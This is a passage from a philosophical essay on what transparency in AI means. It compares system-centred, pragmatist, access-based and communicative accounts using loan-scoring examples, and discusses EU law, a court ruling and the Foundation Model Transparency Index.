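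None of this shows that transparency depends on an audience. An explanation is given to someone, so whether it is good depends on who receives it. A cook explains a soufflé differently to a child than to another cook, but the recipe is the same. Transparency depends on an audience in this way only if it is defined in terms of explanation or understanding, as in Fleisher's account, where a model is transparent to a stakeholder.

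Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, wants researchers to aim at understanding instead of explanation. Traditional theories require an explanation to be true, and he thinks nobody can usually give a true explanation of a black-box model's decisions. But like Fleisher, he thinks people can gain understanding from representations that aren't strictly true. A metro map gets the distances and the positions of the tunnels wrong, but it has the right lines, stations and intersections. It's accurate enough for a passenger changing trains, but useless to an engineer digging a new tunnel.

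Páez says the same about the simplified models that people use to understand complicated ones. A good one must fit the original closely enough, come with a warning about where it fails, and be understandable to its intended users. Researchers had done little to find out which models meet the last condition. He cites an experiment in which decision tables worked better than decision trees or written rules for credit-scoring tasks, but all 51 participants were graduate business students. He also complains that none of the methods in a large survey came with a real experiment on how long people need to understand the simplified model.

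He uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model functions, rather than understanding one of its decisions. His position is less relativist than the phrase "pragmatic turn" suggests. The choice of metro map depends on the passenger, but he insists that the understanding it gives must be objective. He rejects some well-known pragmatic theories of explanation because he thinks they lack any objectivity.

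Páez also sets a higher standard than some other pragmatists. Hayes and colleagues think a counterfactual explanation might be enough for an applicant who wants to contest a decision. Páez doubts that people understand a decision if they know only how the output changes with the input. He compares them to someone who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but can't say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures. This person knows *why* the earth is warming but doesn't *understand* why, because that takes some grasp of how the atmosphere works. By the same reasoning, understanding why an application was refused takes some grasp of the model behind the decision.

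The two positions conflict only if the applicant's purpose is to understand the refusal. If her purpose is to get a loan next year, she may not care whether she understands this year's refusal, as long as the bank keeps the same model. But an account that makes transparency relative to purposes has to treat getting a loan and understanding a refusal as different purposes. It can't assume that a company that has served the first, which is easier, has also served the second.

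### The purpose of the people who built the model

In *The Meanings of Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Greif connects transparency with different purposes by distinguishing technical requirements, ethical and political demands, and epistemic norms, meaning standards for what people should be able to know. He also asks whether transparency is a property of algorithms or of the models they belong to. The answer matters because researchers might make a complex algorithm easier to follow without making the model less opaque.

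In a longer comparison of ways of modelling, he argues that the transparency of a scientific model depends mainly on what the model is for, not on its computational properties. One of his examples is a hydraulic machine from 1950 whose tubes and valves stand for parts of a national economy. Its builders designed it so that people could see the correspondence. A computer program can represent almost anything, so someone may understand every line of the code and still not know which parts are supposed to correspond to something in the world.

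Greif finds the same contrast within AI. Engineers mostly build deep neural networks to perform a task. Researchers in predictive processing use related networks to explain how the brain predicts sensory input. They intend the steps in these networks to match steps in the brain, so a reader knows what to look for.

Suppose two laboratories have identical copies of a small network that recognises faces. One uses it to unlock phones. The other proposes it as a model of human vision and says which layer corresponds to which stage in the brain. On Greif's view, the second copy is presumably more transparent. But although the people in the second laboratory know more about how the network is supposed to relate to the brain, they can't follow its computation any better than the people in the first.

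This makes one kind of transparency depend on the modellers' purpose rather than the audience's, so it doesn't support the idea that a loan model is transparent to a bank's engineers and opaque to its customers.

### Knowable by whom?

The main argument for pragmatism is that whatever is knowable is knowable by someone, so accounts that don't specify an audience have an implicit one. Humphreys mentions an agent in his definition, and Creel considers only the opacity that troubles skilled creators and users.

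One reply is that transparency resembles visibility. A faint star may be invisible to the naked eye but easy to see through binoculars, so whether someone can see it depends on her eyesight and equipment. But its brightness as seen from the earth stays the same when she picks up the binoculars, and helps to explain who can see it. Beisbart similarly treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge, an account with which Hayes and colleagues say they largely agree. A system can have a fixed tendency to resist being known even though some people learn more about it than others.

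The comparison isn't perfect, because systems may have no single order of transparency as stars have of brightness. Under the same sky, anyone who can see a faint star can also see a brighter one. But a doctor can follow a five-item points score based on blood tests and not a five-item score based on ratios from a company's accounts, while the reverse is true for an accountant. A pragmatist can reasonably ask which of the two scores is more transparent in itself.

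The best answer is that "can know" includes what people can learn. The doctor could learn the accounting ratios in a week, and the accountant could learn about the blood tests, so both could come to follow both scores. But neither could follow the language model in case B, however long they studied it. So most differences between audiences disappear once we count what people could learn, leaving only the limits that all humans share.

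On this view, transparency is still relative to human beings. A creature that could hold billions of numbers in mind might find the language model as easy to understand as we find the points score. The pragmatists are right about that much, but it doesn't follow that a system can be transparent to a bank's engineers and opaque to its customers, which is what Zednik and Hayes and colleagues want to say.

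The answer is also little help to an applicant who has a month to appeal and would first have to learn to program. A system-centred account has to call her problem something other than "opacity".

### Change without any change in the system

Opponents of pragmatism object that it allows a system to become more transparent without any change to the system itself. Suppose that everyone who applies for a loan in case D takes a programming course. They can now read the bank's code, so the score has become transparent to them, although the program hasn't changed. It seems strange that the applicants' taking a course could make the system more transparent.

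Pragmatists can reply that a score may become transparent without changing, just as a singer may become famous without changing. Teaching also remedies one of the obstacles that Burrell identified, and it would be odd if we couldn't say that it had worked. But the pragmatists' opponents can describe this success by saying that the applicants can now follow a score that was transparent all along. In this case the two sides agree about what happened and disagree only about how to use the word "transparent".

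Changing the purpose causes more trouble. Suppose the bank in case A announces that the purpose of its transparency policy is to let applicants know that a computer scored them, and adds a sentence saying so to the application form. The sentence is available, accessible, understandable, relevant and sufficient for that purpose, so the bank's scoring is now transparent, even though the bank hasn't revealed any of the items in the score.

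A pragmatist will say that the scoring is transparent if the purpose is to know that a computer was involved, but opaque if the purpose is to check a refusal. Calling it transparent without naming a purpose is like calling a watch waterproof without giving a depth. This is a fair answer to the logical objection. But people often leave out the purpose, in laws as well as in advertisements, and a pragmatist then needs a rule for deciding which purpose counts.

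Hayes and colleagues' notion of moral transparency provides part of such a rule. The bank's sentence fails their test because nobody can learn from it whether the score is fair. But someone still has to decide which values are relevant, and if the bank decides, it may choose the ones easiest to satisfy.

### Questions that people have a right to ask

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, instead start from roles, such as job candidate, recruiter or auditor, and ask which questions people in each role legitimately need answered. The role's rights and duties determine these questions, regardless of what the organisation wants to reveal or whether someone already knows the answers. If loan applicants have a right to contest a refusal, a bank can't satisfy them by announcing a more modest purpose for its disclosures.

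Formally, a role has three parts: its list of legitimate questions, what it knows about the structure of the system, and what it can read from the system in operation. Brännström and colleagues compare the second and third parts to a manual in a drawer and a wall of live gauges. They represent the system as a network of places that hold information, joined by channels that transform it. A question offers several possible descriptions of this network, and a role can answer the question if what it has access to is compatible with only one of them. The system is transparent to the role if the role can answer every question on its list. (They also speak of transparency as a matter of degree, but this formal definition is all-or-nothing.)

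They tried the framework on a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews job candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. One question is whether the tool uses a candidate's CV in the scoring. The network contains no path from the CV to the score, so the answer is no. Another is whether the scoring is automatic. The network doesn't settle this, because it contains three automatic channels and a fourth in which people score the answers. Recruiters couldn't tell from the tool's output which channel had produced a particular candidate's score.

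A hidden channel like this can make visible information much less useful. Suppose a loan applicant sees the points for all five items and her final result, but the bank can override the points through an undisclosed procedure. She can't conclude that the points produced her result, because the hidden procedure may have done so. In the formal framework, the points then count only as a possible side effect. So a bank can disclose most of a process and still leave people unable to answer the question they care about.

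The municipality could use the tool only to collect applications and filter out people who lacked a basic requirement, let its scores replace the first round of scoring by staff, or let its ranking decide who got an interview. Brännström and colleagues judged how well people in each role could answer their own questions under each of these three arrangements.

| Question | Before the tool | Tool only filters | Tool replaces first scores | Tool chooses interviewees |
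|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | answerable | answerable | partly | partly for high-ranked candidates, not for the rest |
| Appeals assessor: do the records show that people followed the procedure? | not answerable | not answerable | partly | partly |

Giving the tool more to do made the recruiter's question harder to answer, because the recruiter no longer assessed all the candidates personally. But it made the assessor's question easier, because the tool kept records, whereas staff had been choosing candidates in meetings without recording their reasons. Brännström and colleagues base these judgments on a single case, and Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment, but the reasons for the judgments are clear. As a result of the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions, and the tool's provider had to disclose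 which candidates people had scored.

This is better evidence for pragmatism than the example of the doctor and the accountant, because no amount of learning would make the two rows match. An arrangement can be more transparent for the recruiter's purposes and less transparent for the assessor's. But the recruiter asks about a candidate, while the assessor asks about records of what the staff did. If they swapped questions and kept the same access, the answers would swap too. So the table may show only that there are several things to know about a process, as Creel's three forms of transparency already suggest, and that people in different roles care about different ones.

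The framework is compatible with a system-centred account of transparency. Before considering any role, Brännström and colleagues ask which questions have answers that are determined by the system's structure. For example, whether the tool uses CVs doesn't depend on who is asking. They then use roles to determine which of these questions matter to someone and whether that person has enough access to answer them. A defender of a system-centred account could call the first step transparency and use other words for the rest.

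The appeal to rights doesn't completely solve the problem of lowered aims either. The formal definition requires a system to answer every question on a role's list, so if the list is empty, any system is transparent to that role, however obscure. Removing a difficult question can also make a system transparent without changing the system itself. Brännström and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine what belongs on the list, and that many organisations find it hard to say what they owe to whom. But their rule does make shortening the list more difficult, because a bank that wants to do so has to argue that applicants have no right to an answer, which is probably harder to defend than a modest statement of purpose.

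Brännström and colleagues also leave out whether people can understand the answers. They accept that this matters, but think it's more important to establish first that the system contains a true answer. So pragmatists disagree about case D. Because the code on the bank's website settles how the score works, Brännström and colleagues could count the score as transparent to applicants who can't read the code, while Hayes and colleagues could not.

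## Is a system transparent if those affected cannot obtain or follow the information?

Pragmatists can disagree about case D, where the loan applicants can download the bank's code but can't read it, because three things can go wrong. The information may not exist, people may be unable to obtain it, or they may get it in a form they can't follow.

If the bank's computer keeps no logs, someone has to start recording what the program does before the bank has anything to release or translate. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016) also separates permission from access. An engineer may have a record on her screen but still need a manager's approval to show it to anyone.

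People can also follow the information they receive without having access to the system it describes. The applicant in case C understands the bank's statement, but the network is still secret, and the bank chose what the statement would mention.

### Seeing the system or hearing about it

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue in *Reclaiming transparency* that statements of that kind aren't transparency at all. They argue that the word originally meant visibility, and that a government was transparent if outsiders could see its minutes, reports and data for themselves. In debates about AI, many authors and policymakers have replaced this with what Busuioc and colleagues call *communication*, in which the owner describes the system but keeps it out of sight. One of their examples is the European expert group whose guidelines list explainability and communication as parts of transparency.

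Busuioc and colleagues are mainly concerned with who controls the information. If a journalist obtains the minutes of a meeting, the officials who attended have to answer for whatever the minutes contain, but if the officials publish a summary instead, they decide what the journalist learns. Busuioc and colleagues say that the European Central Bank once used this kind of control to its advantage. Under pressure to become more transparent, it resisted releasing raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it.

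A truthful explanation can leave out an important part of how a system decides. Suppose that a bank's secret model takes an applicant's income in thousands of euros, subtracts 8 if she lives in one of certain postcodes, and approves the loan if the result is at least 20. An applicant who earns €26,000 and lives in one of those postcodes scores 26 − 8 = 18. She would have got the loan with €2,000 more income or an address outside those postcodes. In its letter, the bank tells her only about the income. The letter is truthful and she understands it, and the conversation could also go well by Esposito's standard. But anyone who could read the model would see the postcode penalty.

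Busuioc and colleagues make the same complaint about counterfactual explanations in general. Several such explanations can fit the same decision, and the company that built the model usually chooses among them. They add that a model's owners can manipulate some explanation tools to hide its biases from outside auditors.

They don't expect most people to read source code, but journalists, researchers, lawyers and regulators can read it on their behalf and raise the alarm. Their main example of what happens without this scrutiny is the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told victims who challenged it that they couldn't access its inputs. Some of the wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster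 care. An outsider with access to the system might have noticed the pattern earlier, whereas a clearer letter to the families might not have helped them much.

This is a reason to prefer case D to case A even if no applicant understands the code. A single programmer who reads it can tell everyone else how the score works. But the code informs nobody unless somebody takes the trouble to read it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, hold that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience.

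The appeal to the word's original meaning is weaker than the argument about control. English speakers also call prose transparent when it's easy to follow, and a word's oldest meaning isn't necessarily the best for a new subject. Even the argument about control concerns only a difference of degree. A bank that publishes its files has already decided what to record and in what format, and it can bury the important file among thousands of unimportant ones. Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure can involve some mediation, though much less than explanation does.

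Busuioc and colleagues also use "communication" in a narrow sense. Conveying information in a form people can follow doesn't require hiding anything, so a bank could publish its whole model and also explain it in plain words. They have no objection to that. They argue well against accepting an explanation *instead of* access, but their argument doesn't show that access is enough for transparency.

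Busuioc and colleagues don't hold a system-centred account either. Creel sets concealment aside because she wants to study what puzzles even skilled people with full access, and on a system-centred account the points score is equally transparent in cases A and D. For Busuioc and colleagues, the score becomes transparent when the bank publishes it. But they also need the system-centred notion. They say that a public authority that can't avoid using an opaque model should take precautions such as publishing the source code. They evidently think the model would still be opaque afterwards, so publication can't be all they mean by transparency.

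### Seeing without understanding

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. They ask whether anyone can open a black box, and whether opening it would be enough. The language model in case B illustrates the problem, since its developer has hidden nothing but nobody can follow how the model gets from a question to an answer.

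Busuioc and colleagues reply that transparency was never meant to govern a system. Disclosure gives a court or parliament the information it needs to start holding someone to account. The court or parliament must then ask questions and demand reasons, and it can impose consequences. If nobody acts on the information, the accountability arrangements are at fault.

That is a fair answer to the complaint about governing, but it leaves the complaint about knowing unanswered. The best answer to the second complaint is that seeing a system can teach people about some aspects of it and not others. Outsiders could use the files in case B to find out whether the training data included a particular newspaper's articles and whether the developer's tests covered medical questions, but not why the model gave a particular patient bad advice. Calling the model simply "transparent" because its files are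 public would hide this difference, and calling it simply "opaque" would suggest that publishing them had achieved nothing.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a different objection to relying on disclosure. She argues that disclosing information without regard for an audience isn't communication. A ministry that posts ten thousand pages of tables on its website has disclosed them, but it may not have informed anyone. When people tell somebody something, they normally consider what the listener already knows, what language she speaks and whether she can check what she hears, but a ministry can publish its tables without considering any of this.

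O'Neill's point can be read as showing that transparency and communication are separate and that the public needs both, or as an argument that transparency must include communication. The first reading seems closer to her own use of "transparency", which Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, takes to mean simply making information available. If Nguyen is right, O'Neill largely agrees with Busuioc and colleagues about what transparency is but disagrees with them about how much good it does.

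### Experts who have to justify themselves

O'Neill also thinks transparency can do harm. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she argued that people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". Employers, for example, may write bland, uninformative references. Nguyen calls this the deception argument, in which experts act as they did before but invent different reasons to give the public.

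Nguyen thinks the effect can be worse, because the demand for transparency can also change what experts do. Experts often have reasons that non-experts can't follow. If they must justify everything to the public, they may take only actions they can justify in simple terms, even when their training would lead them to act differently. He calls this the epistemic intrusion argument.

He gives the example of Charity Navigator, which for much of its existence rated charities mainly on how little they spent on administration and staff. Suppose that two charities each have €1 million for wells, which cost €10,000 each to dig. The first spends 5% of the money on itself and digs 95 wells, but has no engineer, and 40 of the wells fail within a year. The second spends 20% on itself, including an engineer, and digs 80 wells, of which 8 fail. The first charity leaves 55 working wells and the second leaves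 72, but donors who go by administrative costs will prefer the first, even though nobody has deceived them. To keep its donors, the second charity may have to dismiss its engineer.

Nguyen argues that human knowledge is so vast that everyone is a non-expert about most of it, even a nuclear scientist reading a hospital's accounts, so he isn't calling the public stupid. He wants to keep transparency because it exposes corruption and bias, but he thinks people have to decide in each case how much expertise they are willing to lose to prevent abuse.

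For Nguyen, the purpose of making information "available" is to let people use it to make decisions, which they can't do unless they understand it. If an economist puts her spreadsheets on a public server and only other economists can decipher them, she has made them available to the public only in a minimal sense. Nguyen therefore includes communication in what he calls public transparency.

But much of the harm he describes comes from that requirement. The economist's colleagues can read the spreadsheets as they are, so she has less reason to adopt a method that is easy to explain. Nguyen agrees that other forms of transparency reduce the burden, though they don't remove it. So his argument is a reason to distinguish letting qualified people see how something works from making it intelligible to everyone, whichever we call transparency.

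A machine learning model doesn't react to scrutiny, but the people who choose and build it can, like Nguyen's experts. A bank that must justify every refusal to its customers could keep its neural network and send them presentable reasons, as O'Neill would fear. It could also replace the network with a score built from items customers find reasonable, as Nguyen describes. Replacing the network isn't always a loss. Busuioc and colleagues cite Rudin's finding that, in criminal justice, there is no evidence that transparent models predict less accurately. If the simple score is as accurate as the network, the bank loses very little, but if it is less accurate, some people who would have repaid their loans won't get them.

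### When a formula isn't enough

In the Austrian credit dispute, the explanation given to the customer appears to have been wrong. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, recounts that the credit agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the phone operator had refused her a contract because of the same agency's assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that what the agency had told her was false.

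Even if the remark about equal weighting had been true, she would have learned very little from it. She could know that her age and address counted equally without knowing whether either had counted against her.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give her much more, including the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

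The Court of Justice set a different standard, under which neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A firm still has a duty to explain when its system is complicated.

The judges objected to complex formulas sent without any explanation, so the ruling doesn't rule out using a formula as part of a good explanation. If the bank in case A told applicants in plain words how many points each of the five items earned, it would have given them its formula, and they could follow it easily.

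This is a communicative notion of transparency. The preamble to the EU's data protection regulation makes that explicit, since its "principle of transparency" requires information to be easily accessible and easy to understand. By this standard, the bank in case D would fail because its applicants can't read the code. The bank in case C might pass, because the judges said that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A system-centred account reverses both verdicts, because it counts the published points score in case D as transparent and the secret neural network in case C as opaque.

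Under the ruling, the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used, so a letter that mentioned her income but concealed the postcode penalty would probably fall short. But she might understand an explanation without being able to check it. The Vienna court asked whether she must receive enough information to verify what the agency told her. The Court of Justice pointed to her right to check her own data and see her actual credit profile, but it didn't adopt the expert's list.

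The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. A firm that claims a trade secret has to show the material to a court or supervisory authority. This partly achieves what Busuioc and colleagues want, although the public still doesn't see the material.

### Transparent to the organisation that uses the system

Article 13 of the AI Act concerns transparency to a different audience. It requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. No provider has to comply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

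Suppose a software company sells the network in case C to the bank. Under Article 13, the company must be transparent to the bank, which is the deployer, but not to the loan applicants. The article's wording fits Hayes and colleagues' pragmatist definition quite well, because it specifies an audience (deployers) and a purpose (interpreting the output and using it appropriately).

The phrase "sufficiently transparent" in the EU AI Act doesn't specify how much deployers need to know. Busuioc and colleagues found three possible readings of a very similar standard in the European Commission's 2021 draft, which called deployers "users". On the least demanding, a company supplying a system to a bank only has to tell the bank how to read the output and warn it about biases. On a stricter reading, the company has to explain how the system arrives at its results. On the strictest, it has to disclose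 information about the system itself and the logic of its decisions.

The draft also required providers to supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations and human oversight arrangements. Busuioc and colleagues point out that a company could write all of this without revealing how the system works. It could report, for example, that the network's predictions were wrong for 8% of applicants over 30 and 14% of younger ones. The bank would find these figures useful, but they wouldn't explain why the network made those errors.

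Busuioc and colleagues also complained that the draft AI Act gave individuals no right to obtain information about a system. Article 86 of the final Act does give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but they have to ask the deployer, who may know little about the system. Busuioc and colleagues quote a report by the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms had only limited knowledge of them. One minister had no information about an algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. A bank in that position could give its customers only the information its supplier had provided.

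Other parts of the draft Act relied on access instead. Supervisory authorities could obtain a high-risk system's training data and, if they gave reasons, its source code. But they had to keep what they learned confidential, which made it hard to alert journalists or other outsiders. A system could therefore be open to a regulator, interpretable by a bank and completely obscure to the bank's customers, and the Act's drafters and critics use the word "transparency" for all three issues.

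### Counting what companies disclose

The best-known attempt to measure transparency assesses companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models, such as the language model in case B, that people can use for many different tasks. The index, now in its third edition, has 100 indicators, each of which measures whether a company discloses a particular kind of information.

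Of these indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, including the sources of its training data, the pay of the people who produced some of that data, and the energy and water used in training. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including whether the developer publishes the parameters and how it tested for risks. The other 36 concern what happens after release, including how many people use the model, how the company enforces its rules and whether it protects whistleblowers.

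The 13 companies scored 40.69 out of 100 on average. IBM came top with 95, the highest score in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
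| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average score since 2024 doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that they also made several indicators harder to meet, to make sure disclosures were useful. In 2024 every company they scored had submitted a report, but in 2025 they had to gather the information about six companies themselves. Some companies did stop disclosing some information, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

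In the index, transparency means disclosure, though not quite in the sense that Busuioc and colleagues defend. A company can satisfy most of the indicators by making a statement, for example about how much water it used, without showing readers the underlying measurements. A few indicators require more direct access, such as publication of the parameters or the training code. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into describing itself.

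Publishing the parameters makes little difference to the total score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish the parameters of their leading models, but they average only 30 points. Writer, which Wan and colleagues don't count among the open developers, is one of the three highest scorers. Outside researchers who want to trace how a model computes its answers need the parameters and could do little with a list of the company's data suppliers. A journalist investigating how the company obtained its data would prefer the list.

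None of the 100 indicators measures whether anyone can follow how a model gets from a question to an answer. The closest one covers whether users can see the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers, but that text may not reveal what influenced the answer. The developer in case B could therefore earn a high score for a model that its own engineers don't understand. If the indicators were adapted to loans, the bank in case A would score badly even though its clerks can work out every result by hand.

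## Do the reasons for wanting transparency favour one meaning of the word?

A disclosure index that ranks the bank in case A near the bottom looks mistaken if people want transparency so that they can understand a system, but reasonable if they want outsiders to be able to check what a company does. We might therefore settle what transparency is by asking what people want it for. They hope it will bring fair decisions, better medicine, accountable government or other goods, so perhaps we should define it as whatever brings those goods about. Transparency would then be explanation if the goods depend on people receiving explanations, and access if they depend on outsiders getting the files.

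This works only if the goods all depend on the same thing.

### What a loan officer owes an applicant

Many people think it's wrong to decide about loans or parole with a system that nobody understands. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) point out in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that there is no widely accepted account of why. They propose that decision-makers have *duties of consideration* towards decision subjects, which require them to be appropriately sensitive to each subject's moral claims about how the decision should be made. These duties concern both what decision-makers know and what they do, and they argue that using an automated system sometimes violates them.

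Opacity could prevent a loan officer from treating an applicant fairly, even if the officer wants to. Suppose the officer sees only that the applicant has 24 points and needs 30. The applicant's file lists a missed payment, which the officer discovers was the bank's mistake. If the program took off 10 points for it, the fair total is 34 and the applicant should get the loan. If somebody removed the missed payment from the data before the program ran, the fair total is still 24. The officer can't tell from the score alone whether to add the 10 points.

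To find out, the officer needs to know how the score works and what happened on this run, but the applicant doesn't need to know anything. A definition of transparency based on this duty would therefore cover knowledge of the workings and the officer's access to it, but not communication with applicants. The duty also wouldn't rule out every neural network. If the officer can run the application again without the missed payment and compare the results, she can learn what she needs without being able to follow the network's calculations.

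Respect for autonomy, by contrast, requires that the applicant herself be informed. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, hold that access to information is integral to such respect. An officer who knows everything about the score may have considered her case perfectly well, but if the officer tells her nothing, she can't use that knowledge to run her own life.

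### Objecting to a decision that nobody can explain

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, divides transparency into two kinds. *Outward* transparency concerns the developers' values, what the system can and can't do, and whether the user is dealing with a machine. *Functional* transparency concerns the system's inner workings, in general or in a single decision. Walmsley thinks developers can achieve outward transparency simply by being honest, but that functional transparency is often difficult or impossible with machine learning. For those cases he tentatively proposes *contestability* as a substitute, which is people's ability to challenge an output even though nobody can say how the system produced it.

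People can often contest a decision without understanding the system behind it. A patient can dispute a bill for an operation she never had without understanding the hospital's accounts, and a loan applicant can object that she has never missed a payment without knowing what the bank's network does with missed payments. She needs a person with the authority to review her case. Walmsley mentions that American courts have in some cases not let defendants cross-examine COMPAS, the secret system for predicting reoffending, as they could have done with a human witness.

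But Walmsley also gives a reason why contestability might fail an individual. He says that discrimination against a group is in principle easier to detect, because it shows up in statistics, whereas somebody can usually defend a single decision with a plausible argument. Suppose a bank refuses 30 of 100 women and 15 of 100 men with similar finances. The women as a group have a strong complaint. Going by these figures, about half of the 30 would have got their loans if they had been men, but no individual woman can tell whether she is in that half without knowing what counted in her own case.

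Michele Loi and colleagues ask for what they call *design publicity*, in which an organisation publishes the goal its system is meant to serve, how it measures success, and evidence of how well the system does by that measure. A bank might announce that it wants the fewest possible defaults and that 4% of its borrowers default. Applicants could then object that the bank should also care about how many reliable people it turns away. They could have this argument even if nobody could follow the bank's network. The benefit that Loi and colleagues have in mind therefore depends on access and communication, and hardly at all on knowing how the model computes its outputs, though they still call design publicity a form of transparency.

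### Doctors who question the machine's advice

The people who use a system may have their own reasons for wanting to know how it works. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue in *Critical Engagement* that transparent AI can make doctors better at their jobs. They use *critical engagement* to mean treating a system's advice somewhat like a colleague's, by looking at the reasons behind it and deciding whether those reasons should change one's mind.

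In one of their cases, a doctor intends to give one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates and finds that this ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her plan. If the model had been a black box with a better record than hers, she would have had to choose between following her own judgement, knowing it was probably worse, and acting on advice without knowing where her reasoning had gone wrong.

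This benefit requires more than the loan officer's duty does. The doctor has to learn what actually led to the recommendation, so Lim and colleagues count a post-hoc explanation as transparency only if it closely matches the model. She also has to be able to use what she learns. They cite an experiment in which explanations didn't improve clinicians' results when the clinicians hadn't really understood what the explanations implied. So they want systems to give explanations in plain language and doctors to have some training in how AI works. A model that only engineers can follow wouldn't give doctors this benefit.

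Lim and colleagues don't claim that transparency is necessary in medicine, or even that doctors should always prefer it. A hospital has to weigh transparency against accuracy, and a doctor in an emergency may not have time to question a recommendation.

### Is it enough to show that a decision is right?

Savulescu has also defended a much less favourable view of transparency, with the philosopher Anantharaman Muralidharan. They hold that all the usual reasons for wanting transparency are really reasons for wanting something else, which they call *justifiability*. Their argument has four premises.

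1. Transparency shows people how an algorithm reached a decision. Justifiability shows them why the decision is correct, by pointing to the facts that make it correct.
2. Algorithms rarely use those facts themselves. They use proxies, which are other facts that tend to go along with them.
3. So someone who learns how an algorithm reached a decision has usually not learned whether the decision is correct, or why.
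4. For fair procedures, planning, challenging decisions and trust, showing why decisions are correct does at least as well as showing how the algorithm reached them.

If all this is true, nobody has a reason to want transparency from an algorithm that is already justifiable.

Their main example is a patient called Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably blister his mouth and take away his appetite, and Dave sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food with his community. An AI system recommends palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the disease. The recommendation is based partly on Dave's ethnicity, which happens to correlate with his preferences and his risk of side effects. If Dave learns only this, he may reject advice that is right for him, but he can see why it's right if his doctor reminds him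 how much he cares about food.

Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a "justifiable AI" that would provide such reasons. A black-box model makes the recommendation, and then a second program, trained on moral philosophy and other relevant subjects, writes an argument for it. The argument doesn't have to match how the first model reached its recommendation.

The first premise seems right, and Dave's case supports the second and third. But even a proxy can be worth knowing about. Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss a real algorithm that allocated extra health care according to patients' predicted costs. It therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients, who were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. They are right that knowing about the proxy didn't settle whether medical need was the proper standard. But once researchers knew that the algorithm predicted costs, they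 knew to compare those costs with need. A program that wrote a separate argument for each patient's allocation might never have mentioned costs.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, as a case about fairness shows. In another of their examples, the bank refuses a loan to Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680. The second program justifies the refusal on the ground that a score below 720 is too risky. That is a reasonable standard, but the first algorithm typically refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that this is unjust, and they propose comparing the justifications regularly, which would reveal the two thresholds.

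An auditor could detect the bias from the justifications if the program mentioned a threshold every time. But if the program searches for the best argument in each case separately, it might justify rejecting Sam by citing his score, which was below 720, and justify approving a white applicant with the same score by citing unusually large savings. The auditor would find no contradiction between these two arguments. To expose the bias, she could submit Sam's application twice and change only his race. This test would show her what the first algorithm responds to, which a justification need not reveal.

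Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that it doesn't matter what the algorithm responds to. Suppose a banker refuses everyone with a score below 700, while the algorithm that advises her secretly uses 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710, she makes the same decisions, for the same reasons, as she would have without the algorithm, so her procedure is fair. If the algorithm does reject an Indian applicant with 705, she can see that the stated reason doesn't apply to him and give him the loan anyway.

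This is convincing for a banker who checks every case, and Muralidharan and Savulescu define algorithmic decision-making so that a human can always reject the algorithm's advice. But if the bank in case C lets its network decide by itself, nobody checks the refusals. The same assumption supports their claim that, when planning, people should try to satisfy reasonable standards and not the quirks of an algorithm. That is good advice for someone whose application a careful person will read, but the student in Vaassen's example, whose career depends entirely on an algorithm, needs to know what the algorithm will reward.

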